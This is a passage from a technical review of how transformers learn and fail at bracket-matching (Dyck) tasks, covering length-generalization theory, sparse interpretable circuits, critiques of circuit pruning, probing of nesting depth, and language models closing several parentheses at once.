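The failure on unbounded Dyck-1 is more surprising than the one on Dyck-2, since Dyck-1 requires no record of order. At 128 pairs and above, the failing models got between 20% and 33% of the strings right. About a quarter of long random strings return to depth zero only at the end, so a model could get about 25% right without reading the brackets, by always giving the answers that fit such a string. The failing models may have learned little about when the depth returns to zero.

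### Training on short strings and testing on long ones

Huang and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect length generalization on tasks that have a C-RASP program. They study an idealized learner that is given every string up to length n/2. Among all transformers that handle these strings correctly, the learner picks one that is almost the simplest by a particular measure. If the task has a C-RASP program, this transformer is also correct on strings up to length n, once n is large enough. This is because the simplicity measure leaves only finitely many algorithms to choose from, and longer strings eventually rule out each of the wrong ones. For Dyck-1, the guarantee holds even without position encoding.

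Ordinary training uses only a sample of strings and does not search for the simplest solution, so Huang and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained transformers on strings of up to 50 tokens from 17 regular languages (patterns that a machine with finitely many states can recognize) and tested them on strings of up to 150. The models generalized on the 13 languages for which the researchers had found C-RASP programs and failed on the other four. These results support the theory well, although the researchers chose the training settings based on results on strings of up to 100 tokens.

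Altabaa and colleagues set a harder test, training on strings of 8 to 32 pairs and testing on up to 256, eight times the longest training size. For each task they tried 27 configurations, combining three model sizes with nine ways of encoding position, and ran each with five seeds. The table shows the results alongside those of their other two experiments.

| Task | Largest size solved in same-size training | Trained up to 32, solved up to 256 | Solved by a pretrained model at 128 |
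|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1, depth limit 4 | 256 | no | no |
| Dyck-2, depth limit 4 | 256 | no | no |
| Dyck-1, unbounded | 64 | 1 run in 135 | no |
| Dyck-2, unbounded | 64 | no | no |

Unbounded Dyck-1 was the only task on which a model succeeded at 256 pairs. C-RASP is the only one of the seven theories that predicts success on this task and failure on unbounded Dyck-2. Like the transformer in Yang and Chiang's proof, the successful model had a start token and no position encoding. But only one run succeeded, and Altabaa and colleagues did not examine whether it works by comparing averages, as the C-RASP program does.

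The successful run used a model half as wide as those in the first experiment, trained on at most 32 pairs, and it handled strings on which the larger models had failed even after training on strings of that size. The larger models' failure therefore cannot be due to a limit on what this kind of transformer can compute. Position encoding is a likely cause, since the first experiment used only rotary encoding.

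C-RASP is wrong about the two bounded tasks, at least as a guide to length generalization. Both have counting programs, and *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) gives one for Dyck-1 with a depth limit of four that is only six lines long. Still, none of the 135 runs on either task stayed above 90% up to 256 pairs. One possible explanation, which no experiment has tested, is that the depth limit makes the prediction task harder. In unbounded Dyck-1, the model only needs to tell depth zero from everything else, and at depth zero the difference between the two averages is zero at any length. With the limit, the model must also allow another opener at depth three and forbid it at depth four. Around token 400, those depths correspond to differences of about 0.0075 and 0.01, and the boundary between them moves as the text grows.

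The theory does not specify how long the training strings would have to be. Yang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can compute a sufficient length from the size of a C-RASP program, even when the program nests its counts only two deep. Their proof turns each equation in whole numbers into a C-RASP program that accepts some string exactly when the equation has a solution. The number of times a letter occurs in the string serves as the value of a variable. If a sufficient length were computable, checking all strings up to that length would show whether any given equation has a solution, but mathematicians had already proved that no algorithm can do this for all equations. For a restricted part of C-RASP that matches transformers with fixed numerical precision, a length exponential in the program's size is always enough and sometimes necessary. These results concern the worst program of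 a given size, so Dyck-1 itself might need only short strings.

The experiments also do not show that small transformers generally learn counting more easily than lookup. In one of the other tasks, the model had to find the most recent earlier occurrence of the current symbol and return the symbol that followed it. C-RASP predicts that this task is hard because C-RASP lacks content-dependent attention, but 5 of the 27 configurations generalized to length 256, compared with one for Dyck-1. Two such lookups in a row were much harder. Models trained and tested at a single length solved that version only at length 8. The depth-addressed lookup for Dyck-2 also has two steps, a count and then a search, which may be part of why no model generalized on it.

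Of the 16 tasks with a result for length generalization, C-RASP predicted 13 correctly, more than any other theory. Altabaa and colleagues found that "hard" predictions were generally more reliable than "easy" ones across the theories. An "easy" prediction often rests on a hand-built solution that training may never find.

### Pretrained models and the answer format

The last experiment tested five pretrained models: GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-4o mini from OpenAI, DeepSeek-V3.2, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Altabaa and colleagues turned reasoning off because the seven theories describe a single pass through the network. Each prompt explained the task and gave three solved examples of 12 pairs. No model solved any of the four Dyck tasks at 128 pairs (Gemini was not tested on bounded Dyck-2).

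These pretrained models have to do more in the test than the small transformers do. A small transformer outputs the set of possible next tokens at each bracket. A pretrained model reads the whole string, then writes a list with one entry for every prefix, so it also has to keep the entries aligned with the brackets. For 128 pairs the list has 257 entries, and one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. To get 90% of such lists right, a model whose errors are independent can make only about one mistake per 2,400 entries. The failures therefore do not show that the models had lost track of the nesting.

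At medium reasoning effort, GPT-5 solved most of the other tasks up to size 128 but still failed on the Dyck tasks. Altabaa and colleagues think the answer format is the likely reason. That is plausible, because with reasoning the same model could tell whether a path connects two points in a 128-point network, which every theory that covers the problem predicts to be hard in a single pass. Asking GPT-5 for a plain yes or no on long crossed strings would test this explanation, but the experiments did not include this.

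## A circuit that closes Python lists by averaging

Altabaa and colleagues judged transformers by their answers, without tracing how the models produced them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) traced a bracket mechanism inside a trained model. The OpenAI researchers trained small transformers on Python code and studied how one of them chooses between one and two closing brackets at the end of a list. They report that the model uses uniform attention, which C-RASP treats as counting, but computes something cruder than nesting depth.

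### One bracket or two

The list `values = [5, 3, 11` can end with `]`, and `values = [[5, 3, 11` can end with `]]`. The model has a single token for `]]`, so it makes the choice in one prediction. It also has a single token for `],`, which ends every row of a nested list except the last. This makes a bare `]` seldom right inside a nested list, so Gao and colleagues could score the task as a choice between `]` and `]]`. Because all the brackets are square, an exact solution needs a counter but no record of the order in which they opened.

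In an ordinary, dense transformer, almost every weight is nonzero and each neuron has thousands of connections. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the hope that a network with only a few dozen connections per neuron would be easier to follow. After each training step, Gao and colleagues set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. Over the first half of training, they lowered the share they kept, down to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. Most models had eight layers, read up to 256 tokens and used no position encoding. The full training set was 35 billion tokens of Python that two larger OpenAI models had generated.

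The researchers then pruned the models separately for each of 20 small tasks. A node is a single number inside the network, such as the output of one neuron, and pruning learns an on-off switch for each node. Switching a node off freezes it at its average value over the training text. The circuit is the smallest set of nodes that pruning finds that still reaches a loss of 0.15 on the task, which means a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer. At the same loss, circuits from a sparse model were about one sixteenth the size of those from a dense model that predicted code equally well.

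### Detect, average, threshold

The list circuit begins with a detector for opening brackets. The token `[` starts with distinctive values in three channels, which are positions in the list of numbers that a transformer keeps for each token. An attention head in layer 2 adds these values into one number that is active only at opening brackets.

The same head then averages this number over the text so far. An attention score is the product of a query from the current token and a key from an earlier one. In this head the query is nearly zero and the keys are all alike, so every token gets the same weight. The head writes the average into another channel, which Gao and colleagues call the list depth.

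A second head, in layer 4, turns the average into a nearly binary signal of whether the list is nested. It uses the depth channel as its query, so a higher average gives the tokens higher attention scores. The tokens share the attention weight with an attention sink, a learned score that belongs to no token and absorbs weight without passing on any content. If there is only one token, it gets less than 1% of the weight when its score is 5 below the sink's, and more than 99% when it is 5 above. In a flat list, the sink gets most of the weight and the head outputs almost nothing, while in a nested list the tokens get most of it and the head's output makes the model predict `]]`.

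This description omits another 11 attention channels and 48 neurons that survived pruning but that Gao and colleagues judged to be redundant. Layer 3, for example, also writes to the depth channel. Zeroing this contribution raised the model's loss on Python text in general by 0.004, but replacing it with a scaled copy of layer 2's output raised the loss by only 0.0007, so layer 3 seems mostly to amplify what layer 2 has already computed.

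Another of their models closes strings by lookup. A Python string must close with the same type of quote that opened it, single or double. One attention head finds the opening quote and copies its type to the end of the string. These quotes do not nest, so the head can find the right one without tracking nesting depth.

### Density instead of depth

The list circuit has a detector for `[` but none for `]`, so unlike the C-RASP program by Altabaa and colleagues, it cannot subtract the number of closing brackets from the number of opening ones. It also divides the count of opening brackets by the length of the text, which gives a density that does not determine the nesting depth.

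Suppose the detector outputs 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the model predicts `]]` when the average is above 0.15. These values are illustrative, since the trained model has its own scale.

| Text so far | Tokens | Openers | Average | Prediction | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 10 | 1 | 0.10 | `]` | `]` |
| Nested list | 10 | 2 | 0.20 | `]]` | `]]` |
| Nested list | 20 | 2 | 0.10 | `]` | `]]` |
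| Flat list after a stray `[` | 12 | 2 | 0.17 | `]]` | `]` |
| Flat list after another, closed list | 12 | 2 | 0.17 | `]]` | `]` |

A nested list of 20 tokens has the same average as a flat list of 10, so no threshold can give the right answer for both. With a threshold of 0.15, nested lists fail from 14 tokens on. Very short flat lists fail too, because one opener in six tokens gives 0.17. A single threshold can separate one opener from two only if the longest text is less than twice as long as the shortest.

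The length cancels out in the C-RASP program for Dyck-1 because the program compares two averages. The list circuit compares its average with a fixed threshold, so its result still depends on the length.

Real lists vary in length by much more than a factor of two. Notes from a talk by Leo Gao, also titled *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, suggest that the model handles this with an attention sink, which can act like a large number of extra tokens and so make the average behave more like a sum. Suppose the sink in the averaging head counts for as much as 100 tokens. The head's average is then 1/(n + 100) for a text of n tokens with one opener, and 2/(n + 100) for one with two. A single threshold can separate flat lists of 7 tokens or more from nested lists of up to 113, but longer nested lists can again be confused with flat ones.

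The effect of length also depends on the shape of the list. If each number, each comma between numbers and the closing `],` is one token, a row of two numbers such as `[5, 3],` takes five tokens, one of which is an opener. A table of such rows keeps the average near 0.2, above the illustrative threshold, however long it gets. Rows of ten numbers take 21 tokens each and lower the average to about 0.05. Text before the list matters too, because the head averages over all the text so far. A long function without square brackets would lower the average for a nested list below it, just as extra elements would.

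The circuit is thus a shortcut that gives the right answer on typical lists without computing nesting depth. On the lists in the task, the depth channel does take three distinct values: one outside lists, one in flat lists and one in nested lists.

### Two failures predicted in advance

Gao and colleagues used the circuit to predict mistakes the model would make. If the circuit responds to opening brackets anywhere in the text, a stray one before the list should raise the average. They put the comment `# Don't get distracted: [` above a flat list that began `values = [5, 3, 11, 3, 12`, and the model closed the list with `]]` instead of `]`. They do not report the probability of this answer or how often such comments cause the error.

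This failure fits the circuit, but a better mechanism could fail in the same way. The bracket in the comment never closes, so an exact depth counter that treated comments as code would also reach a depth of two, and a stack would hold two open brackets. The example shows that the model, unlike Python, does not ignore comments, but not that it fails to subtract closing brackets. A comment containing a complete list, such as `[1]`, would be a sharper test, because a depth counter would return to zero after it while the density of opening brackets would still be higher. Gao and colleagues report no such test.

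The second prediction was that a nested list would look flat to the model if it was long enough. Gao and colleagues tested the unpruned model, with all its other nodes active, on lists of up to about 70 elements, and on the longer ones it wrongly preferred `]`. In their plot, the probability of the right answer (on an axis from 0.2 to 0.8) falls together with the value in the depth channel (on an axis from 0.1 to 0.275). Extra numbers change neither the depth nor the contents of a stack, so this failure does count against both an exact counter and an exact stack. For the misleading comment, they say only that it fools "the model", without specifying whether that model was pruned.

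Gao and colleagues also found that long lists mislead dense models of similar capability, though they give no figures for this and do not report trying the misleading comment on dense models. The finding shows that the failure is not peculiar to sparse training, but it is weaker evidence that dense models use the same circuit, because other mechanisms could produce the same error. Very long rows are probably more common in flat lists than in nested ones, so a model might favour `]` after a long row for that reason alone. A lookup can also become less precise as the text gets longer.

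Sparse and dense models tend to predict the same tokens poorly, though two models can make similar errors by different methods. According to the notes on Gao's talk, their losses on individual tokens have a correlation of 0.93, compared with 0.94 for two dense models trained from different random starting values.

Gao and colleagues compared mechanisms more directly by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's. They changed a channel in the sparse model that encodes quote type, then used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. The same method had a smaller effect on a task about colons. They did not test it on list depth, so it is still unknown whether dense models average brackets, and larger models' mistakes with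 several closing parentheses may have a different cause.

### Doubts about pruned circuits

The description of the circuit depends on pruning, which can mislead. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, applied the method to two-layer models trained on simple stories. Drori mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits, but found that some of these circuits did not work the way the full model did.

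One circuit completes sentences such as "when mia was at the park, she" with the right pronoun. In the full model, an attention head attends from the end of the text to the name. Pruning removed everything the head used to compute its attention scores, so its attention in the circuit is uniform. The circuit still produces the right pronoun because the numbers the head averages are large at names and close to zero everywhere else.

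The list circuit has the same form, with uniform attention over a detector that responds to one kind of token. In the full model, the head in layer 2 might attend mainly to opening brackets, and pruning might have hidden this. Gao and colleagues checked a similar point for the string-closing circuit, where the query appears to be constant. Fixing it at a constant value throughout the training text raised the loss less than a fifth as much as setting it to zero. They report no such check for the averaging head.

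Drori also found that pruning could produce a circuit for a nonsensical task, predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 nodes were enough for more than 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for the real pronoun task. Some nodes also changed their function. One responded to male names in the full model but to female names, with the opposite sign, in the circuit.

The final normalization step, which rescales the activations before the model makes its prediction, may partly explain this. Pruning removes many contributions and shrinks the total, so normalization magnifies whatever remains. A few nodes with a weak effect in the full model can then determine the answer. When Drori kept the scaling factors at their values from the full model, the circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss, and they were not reliably more faithful.

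Drori's clearest test compared circuits with the full model on inputs unlike those used for pruning. The model had to complete sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". In all the sentences used for pruning, the two people were of opposite genders. A circuit could therefore find the right pronoun by matching the first person's gender, which is the right rule, or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. When both people had the same gender, the full model still gave the right pronoun a probability of 81% on average. Drori pruned the model 100 times from different random starting points and kept the 77 circuits that reached the target loss. Many of these gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on the same-gender sentences, so they must have used the wrong rule.

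None of Drori's three tasks involved brackets. Drori also set the removed nodes to zero instead of to their averages, and suggests that averages might have given more faithful but larger circuits. The criticism makes good performance after pruning weak evidence for the list circuit, but does not show that the circuit is wrong. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits fall short of the strictest tests of faithfulness. They chose the three circuits they studied by hand partly because these looked simple.

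The successful predictions are better evidence because they concern inputs unlike those used for pruning. Many of Drori's circuits failed a test of this kind. The long lists matter more, because Gao and colleagues saw the unpruned model fail on them too, and the depth channel's value fell when it did. If the head attended only to opening brackets, extra numbers would not have lowered its output.

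Extra tokens would lower the average even if opening brackets got more weight than other tokens. Suppose each opening bracket gets ten times the weight of any other token. The two opening brackets in a nested list then get 20/28, or 0.71, of the total weight if the list has 10 tokens, and 20/38, or 0.53, if it has 20. The single opening bracket in a flat list of 10 tokens also gets 0.53. For any fixed ratio of weights, a nested list gives the same value as a flat list half as long. The failure on long lists is therefore good evidence that the full model uses some measure of bracket density, but it cannot show that the attention is uniform.

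Anyone can check this, because OpenAI released the weights of the sparse models along with the pruned circuits. The simplest test would be to compare the averaging head's attention weights before and after pruning. A commenter on Drori's article proposes a stricter test for pruned circuits in general, in which an adversary chooses which discarded nodes to switch off to maximize the loss. A circuit that works only because of a lucky choice of removed nodes should fail this test.

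## Which solution training finds

The list circuit was produced by one training run. Another run on the same data can produce a different solution, and the two may give the same answers on every kind of string seen in training but different answers on new kinds. Bracket tasks make this easy to study because researchers can design training data that fit two rules equally well.

### Two rules for the same labels

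Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to judge whether a string of round brackets is correctly nested. Two rules give the right answer on all the training data. The equal-count rule accepts a string if it has as many closers as openers. The nested rule also requires that closers never outnumber openers when the string is read from left to right, so it is the full test for Dyck-1.

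| String | Equal counts? | Nested? | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())()` | yes | yes | training, labelled correct |
| `(()(((` | no | no | training, labelled incorrect |
| `())(()` | yes | no | held out |

Every nested string has equal counts, so the two rules disagree only on the third row, where strings have equal counts but are not nested. Of the 184,756 strings of 20 brackets with equal counts, 167,960 are not nested. Li and colleagues kept all third-row strings out of training. Their training set had 200,000 distinct strings of 2 to 40 brackets, half from the first row and half from the second, and each model saw every string five times. They then tested the models on 1,000 strings from the third row. A model would accept all of these if it followed the equal-count rule and reject them all if it followed the nested rule.

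Every model was right on at least 99% of new strings of the familiar kinds. Their results on the held-out strings varied widely, most visibly with the number of layers.

| Layers | Models | Accepted every held-out string | Rejected at least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 61 | 0 |
| 2 | 90 | 0 | 15 |
| 3 | 90 | 5 | 13 |

24% of the models followed the equal-count rule perfectly, and about 10% came close to the nested rule. Only three models rejected all 1,000 strings. No one-layer model learned the nested rule, which is consistent with the C-RASP program for Dyck-1 requiring a second attention layer.

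Of the 180 models with two or three layers, 147 rejected some of the held-out strings but fewer than 90%, so many of them can't be clearly matched to one rule. These results are less clear-cut than Li and colleagues' conclusion, based on a plot of the models' judgments, that rule-following is a matter of distinct categories.

One group of 18 models instead judged held-out strings by their first bracket, accepting those that began with an opener and rejecting those that began with a closer. They were right about 55% of the time, because half of all equal-count strings begin with a closer, and removing the nested ones, which all begin with an opener, raises that share to 55% for strings of 20 brackets. These models cannot have used the same rule on familiar strings, because it would have got half of the incorrect ones wrong. Li and colleagues suggest that the first-bracket rule is left over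 from an early stage of training. All 18 models had one layer and were trained without weight decay, a penalty that shrinks unneeded weights. All the one-layer models trained with weight decay followed the equal-count rule.

Changing only the random starting weights, or only the order of the training strings, could also move a model's score on the held-out strings by more than 90 percentage points. LSTMs varied less, and every one rejected over 60% of the held-out strings. A recurrent network that keeps a running count reaches the negative value before the end of the string, which may make the violation easier to detect.

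### Reading the rule from the attention

In 2022 Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, reverse-engineered a three-layer parenthesis classifier and described its nested rule as two checks. An early attention head averaged over the tokens that follow each position. Later heads used these averages to test whether the numbers of opening and closing parentheses match and whether the running count is valid at every position. The first check alone is the equal-count rule, so a model can learn that half of the nested rule and stop there if the data never require the other half.

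Li and colleagues looked for traces of the second check. They call a token a violation if more closers than openers have appeared by that point. Using only familiar strings, they searched for heads whose attention from the end of the string differs between violations and other tokens. Of the two- and three-layer models with such a head, 96% rejected more than half of the held-out strings. However, about a third of the models that rejected more than half had no such head.

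When Li and colleagues had already seen other models with the same number of layers, number of heads and weight decay, these settings predicted a model's rule even better than its attention heads did. When they had not seen the settings before, the settings were nearly useless for prediction, but the attention heads still helped.

An attention head can predict that a model follows the nested rule without helping the model apply it. When Li and colleagues forced all attention to be uniform, models whose heads always favoured violations got worse at rejecting the held-out strings, as expected. Models got better if their heads favoured violations only when the string ended in one, and otherwise favoured the remaining tokens. Heads of this second kind predicted the nested rule just as well as the first, yet they interfered with applying it. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average,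 so an intervention that looks harmless on familiar inputs can still change what a model does on unfamiliar ones.

### Changing the rule by changing the data

If the data allow several solutions, changing the data might determine which one training finds. Wang and Murfet (2026) tried this on the same task in *Patterning*, without adding any string on which the two rules give different answers.

Their method relies on the local learning coefficient, λ. Each solution is surrounded by a region of weight settings whose loss is within some tolerance of the solution's own. Halving the tolerance divides the volume of this region by about 2^λ, so a low λ means that many small changes to the weights do little harm. In Bayesian theory, if two solutions fit n training examples equally well, the data favour the one with the lower λ by odds of roughly n^Δλ to one, where Δλ is the difference between their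 λ values. With 200,000 examples, a difference of 0.5 gives odds of about 450 to one.

Ordinary training starts from one random point and moves downhill on the loss, so it does not sample solutions with these probabilities. Wang and Murfet treat the connection between the probabilities and training as a hypothesis. If it held exactly, almost all runs on the same data should learn the same rule, but the runs on the original data split between the two rules. Still, the theory predicts that data that raise λ for only one rule should push training towards the other, and this can be tested.

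To find such data, Wang and Murfet estimated how giving more weight to each training string would change λ in 30 models that covered the range from one rule to the other. Two kinds of string stood out. "Almost nested" strings are correct except for two extra closers at the end, as in `(())))`. "Almost equal" strings have two more brackets of one kind than the other, and the running count spends more time below zero than above it, as in `)())()`. Both rules reject both kinds. Wang and Murfet generated more of each and trained 100 new models on each version of the data.

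| Training data | Intended effect | Measured effect on λ | Mean share of held-out strings rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | none | 31.0% |
| More almost-nested strings | raise λ for the nested rule | rose for the nested rule, hardly changed for equal-count | 0.4% |
| More almost-equal strings | raise λ for the equal-count rule | fell for both, most for the nested rule | 49.7% |

With the almost-nested strings, all 100 models learned the equal-count rule, although one might expect near misses of correct nesting to teach a model to nest. The almost-equal strings moved training towards the nested rule, but by making that rule easier to hold, when the intention was to make the equal-count rule harder to hold. Wang and Murfet think the changes to the data may have been too large for their estimates, which assume very small changes.

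The experiment is good evidence that the mix of ordinary training examples can determine how a model handles strings outside its training data. The method is demanding in practice because it starts from trained models that already follow each of the two rules. Anyone who knows which strings separate the rules could simply add some of them to the training set.

### High accuracy without a stack-like pattern

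The two rules can be told apart by their answers, but with several bracket types and a depth limit, models can give the same answers and still differ internally. Earlier researchers had seen attention heads that pick out the last unclosed bracket, much as a stack would. Wen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, asked how typical such heads are.

Researchers trained transformers with two layers and one head on strings of fewer than 28 brackets. The strings used two types of bracket, nested at most four deep. All the models chose the correct closing bracket at least 97% of the time, but most of their attention patterns did not look like a stack. The patterns also varied between runs. Across 40 random starting points, two models' patterns on the same string differed by 2.2 on average, compared with 2.85 for randomly generated patterns.

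The 97% is easier to reach than it looks. By a rough calculation for this distribution, a model that knew only the previous bracket and how many brackets of each type were open would be right about 94% of the time. Some of the models with odd patterns might therefore not track the whole stack. But this cannot be the full explanation, because Wen and colleagues also trained models with attention fixed to be uniform, and these got over 99%.

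Their theory explains how that is possible. Suppose the first layer has computed each bracket's type and depth, and the second layer sums contributions from all the earlier tokens. If a matched pair such as `[]` added anything to this sum, a thousand such pairs would add a thousand times as much. After normalization, this would outweigh the one open bracket that decides the answer. To be right at every length, a model must therefore make the contributions of each opener and its closer cancel. Wen and colleagues call this the balance condition. They prove that it is also sufficient, given suitable codes from the first layer and a large enough feed-forward network after the second.

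In the prefix `([]([]`, the two square pairs cancel in the sum, leaving a round bracket at level 1 and another at level 2. The feed-forward network only has to identify the deeper one and predict `)`. The sum represents the whole stack, as do the counts for each level and type in the C-RASP program by Altabaa and colleagues.

The balance condition requires the attention an opener receives, relative to its own closer, to be the same whichever token is attending. It does not require the top of the stack to receive the most attention, so many patterns satisfy it, and uniform attention is the simplest. A researcher who looked only at the attention would not see the stack that the model computes from it.

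Trained models met the condition only roughly, and the further they were from it, the worse they did on strings of 400 to 500 brackets. Wen and colleagues then penalized models during training when adding matched pairs to the front of a string changed their predictions for it. Models trained this way came closer to balance and did better on long strings. Like the altered data in *Patterning*, the penalty changed which solution training found, although the original task stayed the same.

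However, models with different weights can still use the same method. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) describes a small bracket model with a depth counter, a check that each closing bracket has the right type, and a flag that stays on after any violation. Separate runs ended with different interior weights and different labels for the same features where the network reads its input and writes its output.

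### Models that look up the opener

Some trained models do attend to the top of the stack, and need to. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained models with two layers and one head on strings with 20 bracket types and a depth limit of ten. On closers at least ten positions after their openers, the models were between 98.2% and 100% accurate. In the largest version, the second layer gave at least 98% of its attention to the bracket at the top of the stack, compared with about 1.3% under uniform attention.

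Sharma and colleagues then blocked this connection by setting its attention weight to zero. They measured the effect on four harder versions of the task, with up to 40 bracket types and depth limits of up to 18. Accuracy fell by 0.967 on average (on a scale from 0 to 1), compared with 0.014 when they blocked a random connection.

| Bracket types | Depth limit | Normal accuracy | Top-of-stack connection blocked | Guessing among the types |
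|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 99.99% | 4.6% | 5.0% |
| 30 | 14 | 99.81% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| 40 | 10 | 99.93% | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| 40 | 18 | 99.86% | 2.7% | 2.5% |

The model then does almost exactly as well as it would by picking a type at random. No other route through the network makes up for the missing connection.

A second experiment locates the step more precisely. Sharma and colleagues replaced an opener with one of another type, so that the model predicted the wrong closer. They then copied activations from the original run into the altered one, at the position where the model makes the prediction. This never restored the right answer when done before the second layer's attention, and always did when done after it. The later copy was bound to work, because everything after that point depends only on the restored activations. But if the position had held a usable list of open brackets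 before the second layer's attention, the earlier copy should have helped too. The models therefore seem to look up the type in the earlier text when they need it, rather than carry a stored stack forward.

Training does not always lead to this arrangement. One further run reached similar accuracy with the specialized attention in the first layer. Attention scores in that layer can depend only on each token's type and position, because the network has not yet computed any depths. This model therefore cannot be finding the opener by its depth there, and Sharma and colleagues do not say how it does find it. They saw a similar split between models in a simple language task, where a model had to make a verb agree with a subject several words earlier. Blocking the second layer's connection to the subject reduced three of four models to guessing, but the fourth also got the information through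 its first layer.

The number of bracket types may partly explain why these models learned a lookup when most of those in the 2023 study had patterns unlike a stack's. A model that averages has to include the type at every level in its sum, and with 20 types and ten levels, that is a lot to fit into as few as 16 numbers per token. A lookup has to return only one type. This explanation is untested, and the two studies also differ in string length and amount of training.

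### Whether the models use depth

A lookup by depth needs an accurate depth, so one would expect to find it inside these models. In *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, Tiwari, Gupta and Hahn (2025) trained one-layer transformers on Dyck-1 and on shuffles of two, four and six bracket types. Their probes recovered the depth of each type with high accuracy but did no better than chance on randomized depths, so the probes had not simply memorized their data. The method also found the depth in a transformer compiled from a known program for Dyck-1. Finding the depths does not show that the models use them, and Tiwari and colleagues explicitly make no claim about whether the depths affect the output.

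Sharma and colleagues tested whether the model uses the depth that a probe can read from its activations, and their results at first suggest that it does not. The depth their probe predicted had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth in the original task, but removing the probe's direction from the activations had no effect on accuracy in the harder versions. They also fitted a probe for the distance between two brackets in the tree that the nesting forms. Removing the eight main directions for distance lowered accuracy by 0.015, while removing eight random directions lowered it by 0.485.

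In another test, they took the queries and keys of the second layer's attention and removed the directions found by probing. This time the effect was large. Removing eight directions reduced the share of attention on the top of the stack by 0.78, and removing 32 reduced it by 0.89. Removing them from only the queries or only the keys also did considerable damage. Keeping only these directions did harm too.

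One would expect these results from a lookup by depth. The query would hold the current depth and the keys the depths of the openers, so the lookup would need both. It would also need position to choose the latest of several openers at the same depth. But the evidence is indirect. Sharma and colleagues do not say whether the directions they removed came from the depth probe or the distance probe, and they report no comparison with random directions for this test. A more informative test would be to raise the depth in a query by one and check whether the attention moves to an opener one level deeper.

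The design of Sharma and colleagues' test helps explain the contrast between the two tests. They fitted their probes to the output of the final layer and apparently removed the directions there too. The lookup is over by then, so removing the depth cannot misdirect it. Their accuracy score would also miss some uses of depth at the output, because it measures only whether the model closes a bracket with the right type, and the model needs the depth to know whether it may open or close a bracket at all.

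Jiang's objection to removing a single direction is another reason for doubt, because it applies to both small and large effects. Suppose a network stores the same number in two places and a probe finds the first copy. If the rest of the network uses the second copy, deleting the first will not change the network's answers, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that the network never needed the number. If the rest of the network uses the first copy, deleting it will make the answers worse even though the number is still available in the second.

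Removing 32 directions, as in Jiang's tests on Mamba, reduced a four-layer transformer's accuracy above chance by 83%, compared with 4% for random directions. But Jiang had trained this model to report depth too, so the result does not carry over to models that predict brackets.

The argument weakens one half of the Sharma result. The near-zero effect of removing the depth direction is not evidence that the models do without depth, because Sharma and colleagues did not report fitting a new probe afterwards. Removing random directions did more harm than removing the probe's own distance directions, but this may only mean that the probe's directions carried little of the layer's activity, another problem Jiang warns about. Li and colleagues similarly conclude from their own experiments that an intervention with no effect is weak evidence against a proposed mechanism.

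The other half of the argument still holds, because blocking an attention connection does not depend on a probe having found the right direction. It stops everything that would have passed from the opener along that connection, however the network encodes it. But the blocked head has to attend to something else, and it may return a wrong type that overrides correct information elsewhere. The collapse therefore shows that the prediction follows this head but does not rule out a hidden stored stack, which the copying experiment makes unlikely.

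What a model is trained to predict also affects what it records. Jiang gave four-layer transformers the same Dyck-2 strings but trained some to report the type of bracket at the top of the stack and others to report the depth. On test cases where the bracket type can't be inferred from counts, a probe of the third layer identified it with 96% accuracy in the first group and 54% in the second, compared with 50% for guessing. The difference disappeared in models with 1.4 billion parameters once Jiang compared them at the same task accuracy.

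## How language models close several parentheses at once

Most of the models in the experiments so far were trained only on brackets. A model trained on ordinary text and code may learn many ways of closing a bracket, and these can give different answers. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) found such conflicts in seven language models, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, that were given Python calls such as `print(str(str(423` to complete.

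### One token for up to four parentheses

In the Dyck experiments every bracket is a separate token, so a model closes one bracket at a time and only has to detect whether another is still open. The tokenizers of these seven models, which cut text into tokens, have single tokens for `)`, `))`, `)))` and `))))`, and split longer runs into these pieces. The call above needs `)))`, so the model has to determine in one prediction that exactly three parentheses need closing, which a check for zero can't establish.

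A model that begins with `))` when four closing parentheses are needed could in principle add another `))`, but Rai and colleagues found that this hardly ever works. This is probably because four closing parentheses in a row nearly always appear in the training text as the single token `))))`, so one `))` rarely follows another there.

Each prompt consists of a comment, such as `#print the string 423`, and an unfinished line of code. Rai and colleagues made 350 training prompts, 150 development prompts and 150 test prompts for each depth from one to four. They used the training prompts to analyse the models, without changing the weights, and the development prompts to choose settings. Only the three-digit number varies between prompts of the same depth. The table gives accuracy in percent.

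| Model | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 100 | 100 | 49 | 0 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 100 | 100 | 93 | 0 |
| GPT-2 Large | 100 | 100 | 88 | 0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama2-7b | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| CodeLlama-7b | 99 | 100 | 98 | 87 |
| Pythia-6.9b | 100 | 100 | 100 | 83 |

Larger models did not always do better. GPT-2 XL failed every prompt at depth three, while GPT-2 Small got about half of them right. But the 150 prompts at each depth test nearly the same thing, so even a small preference for the wrong token can produce a score of 0%.

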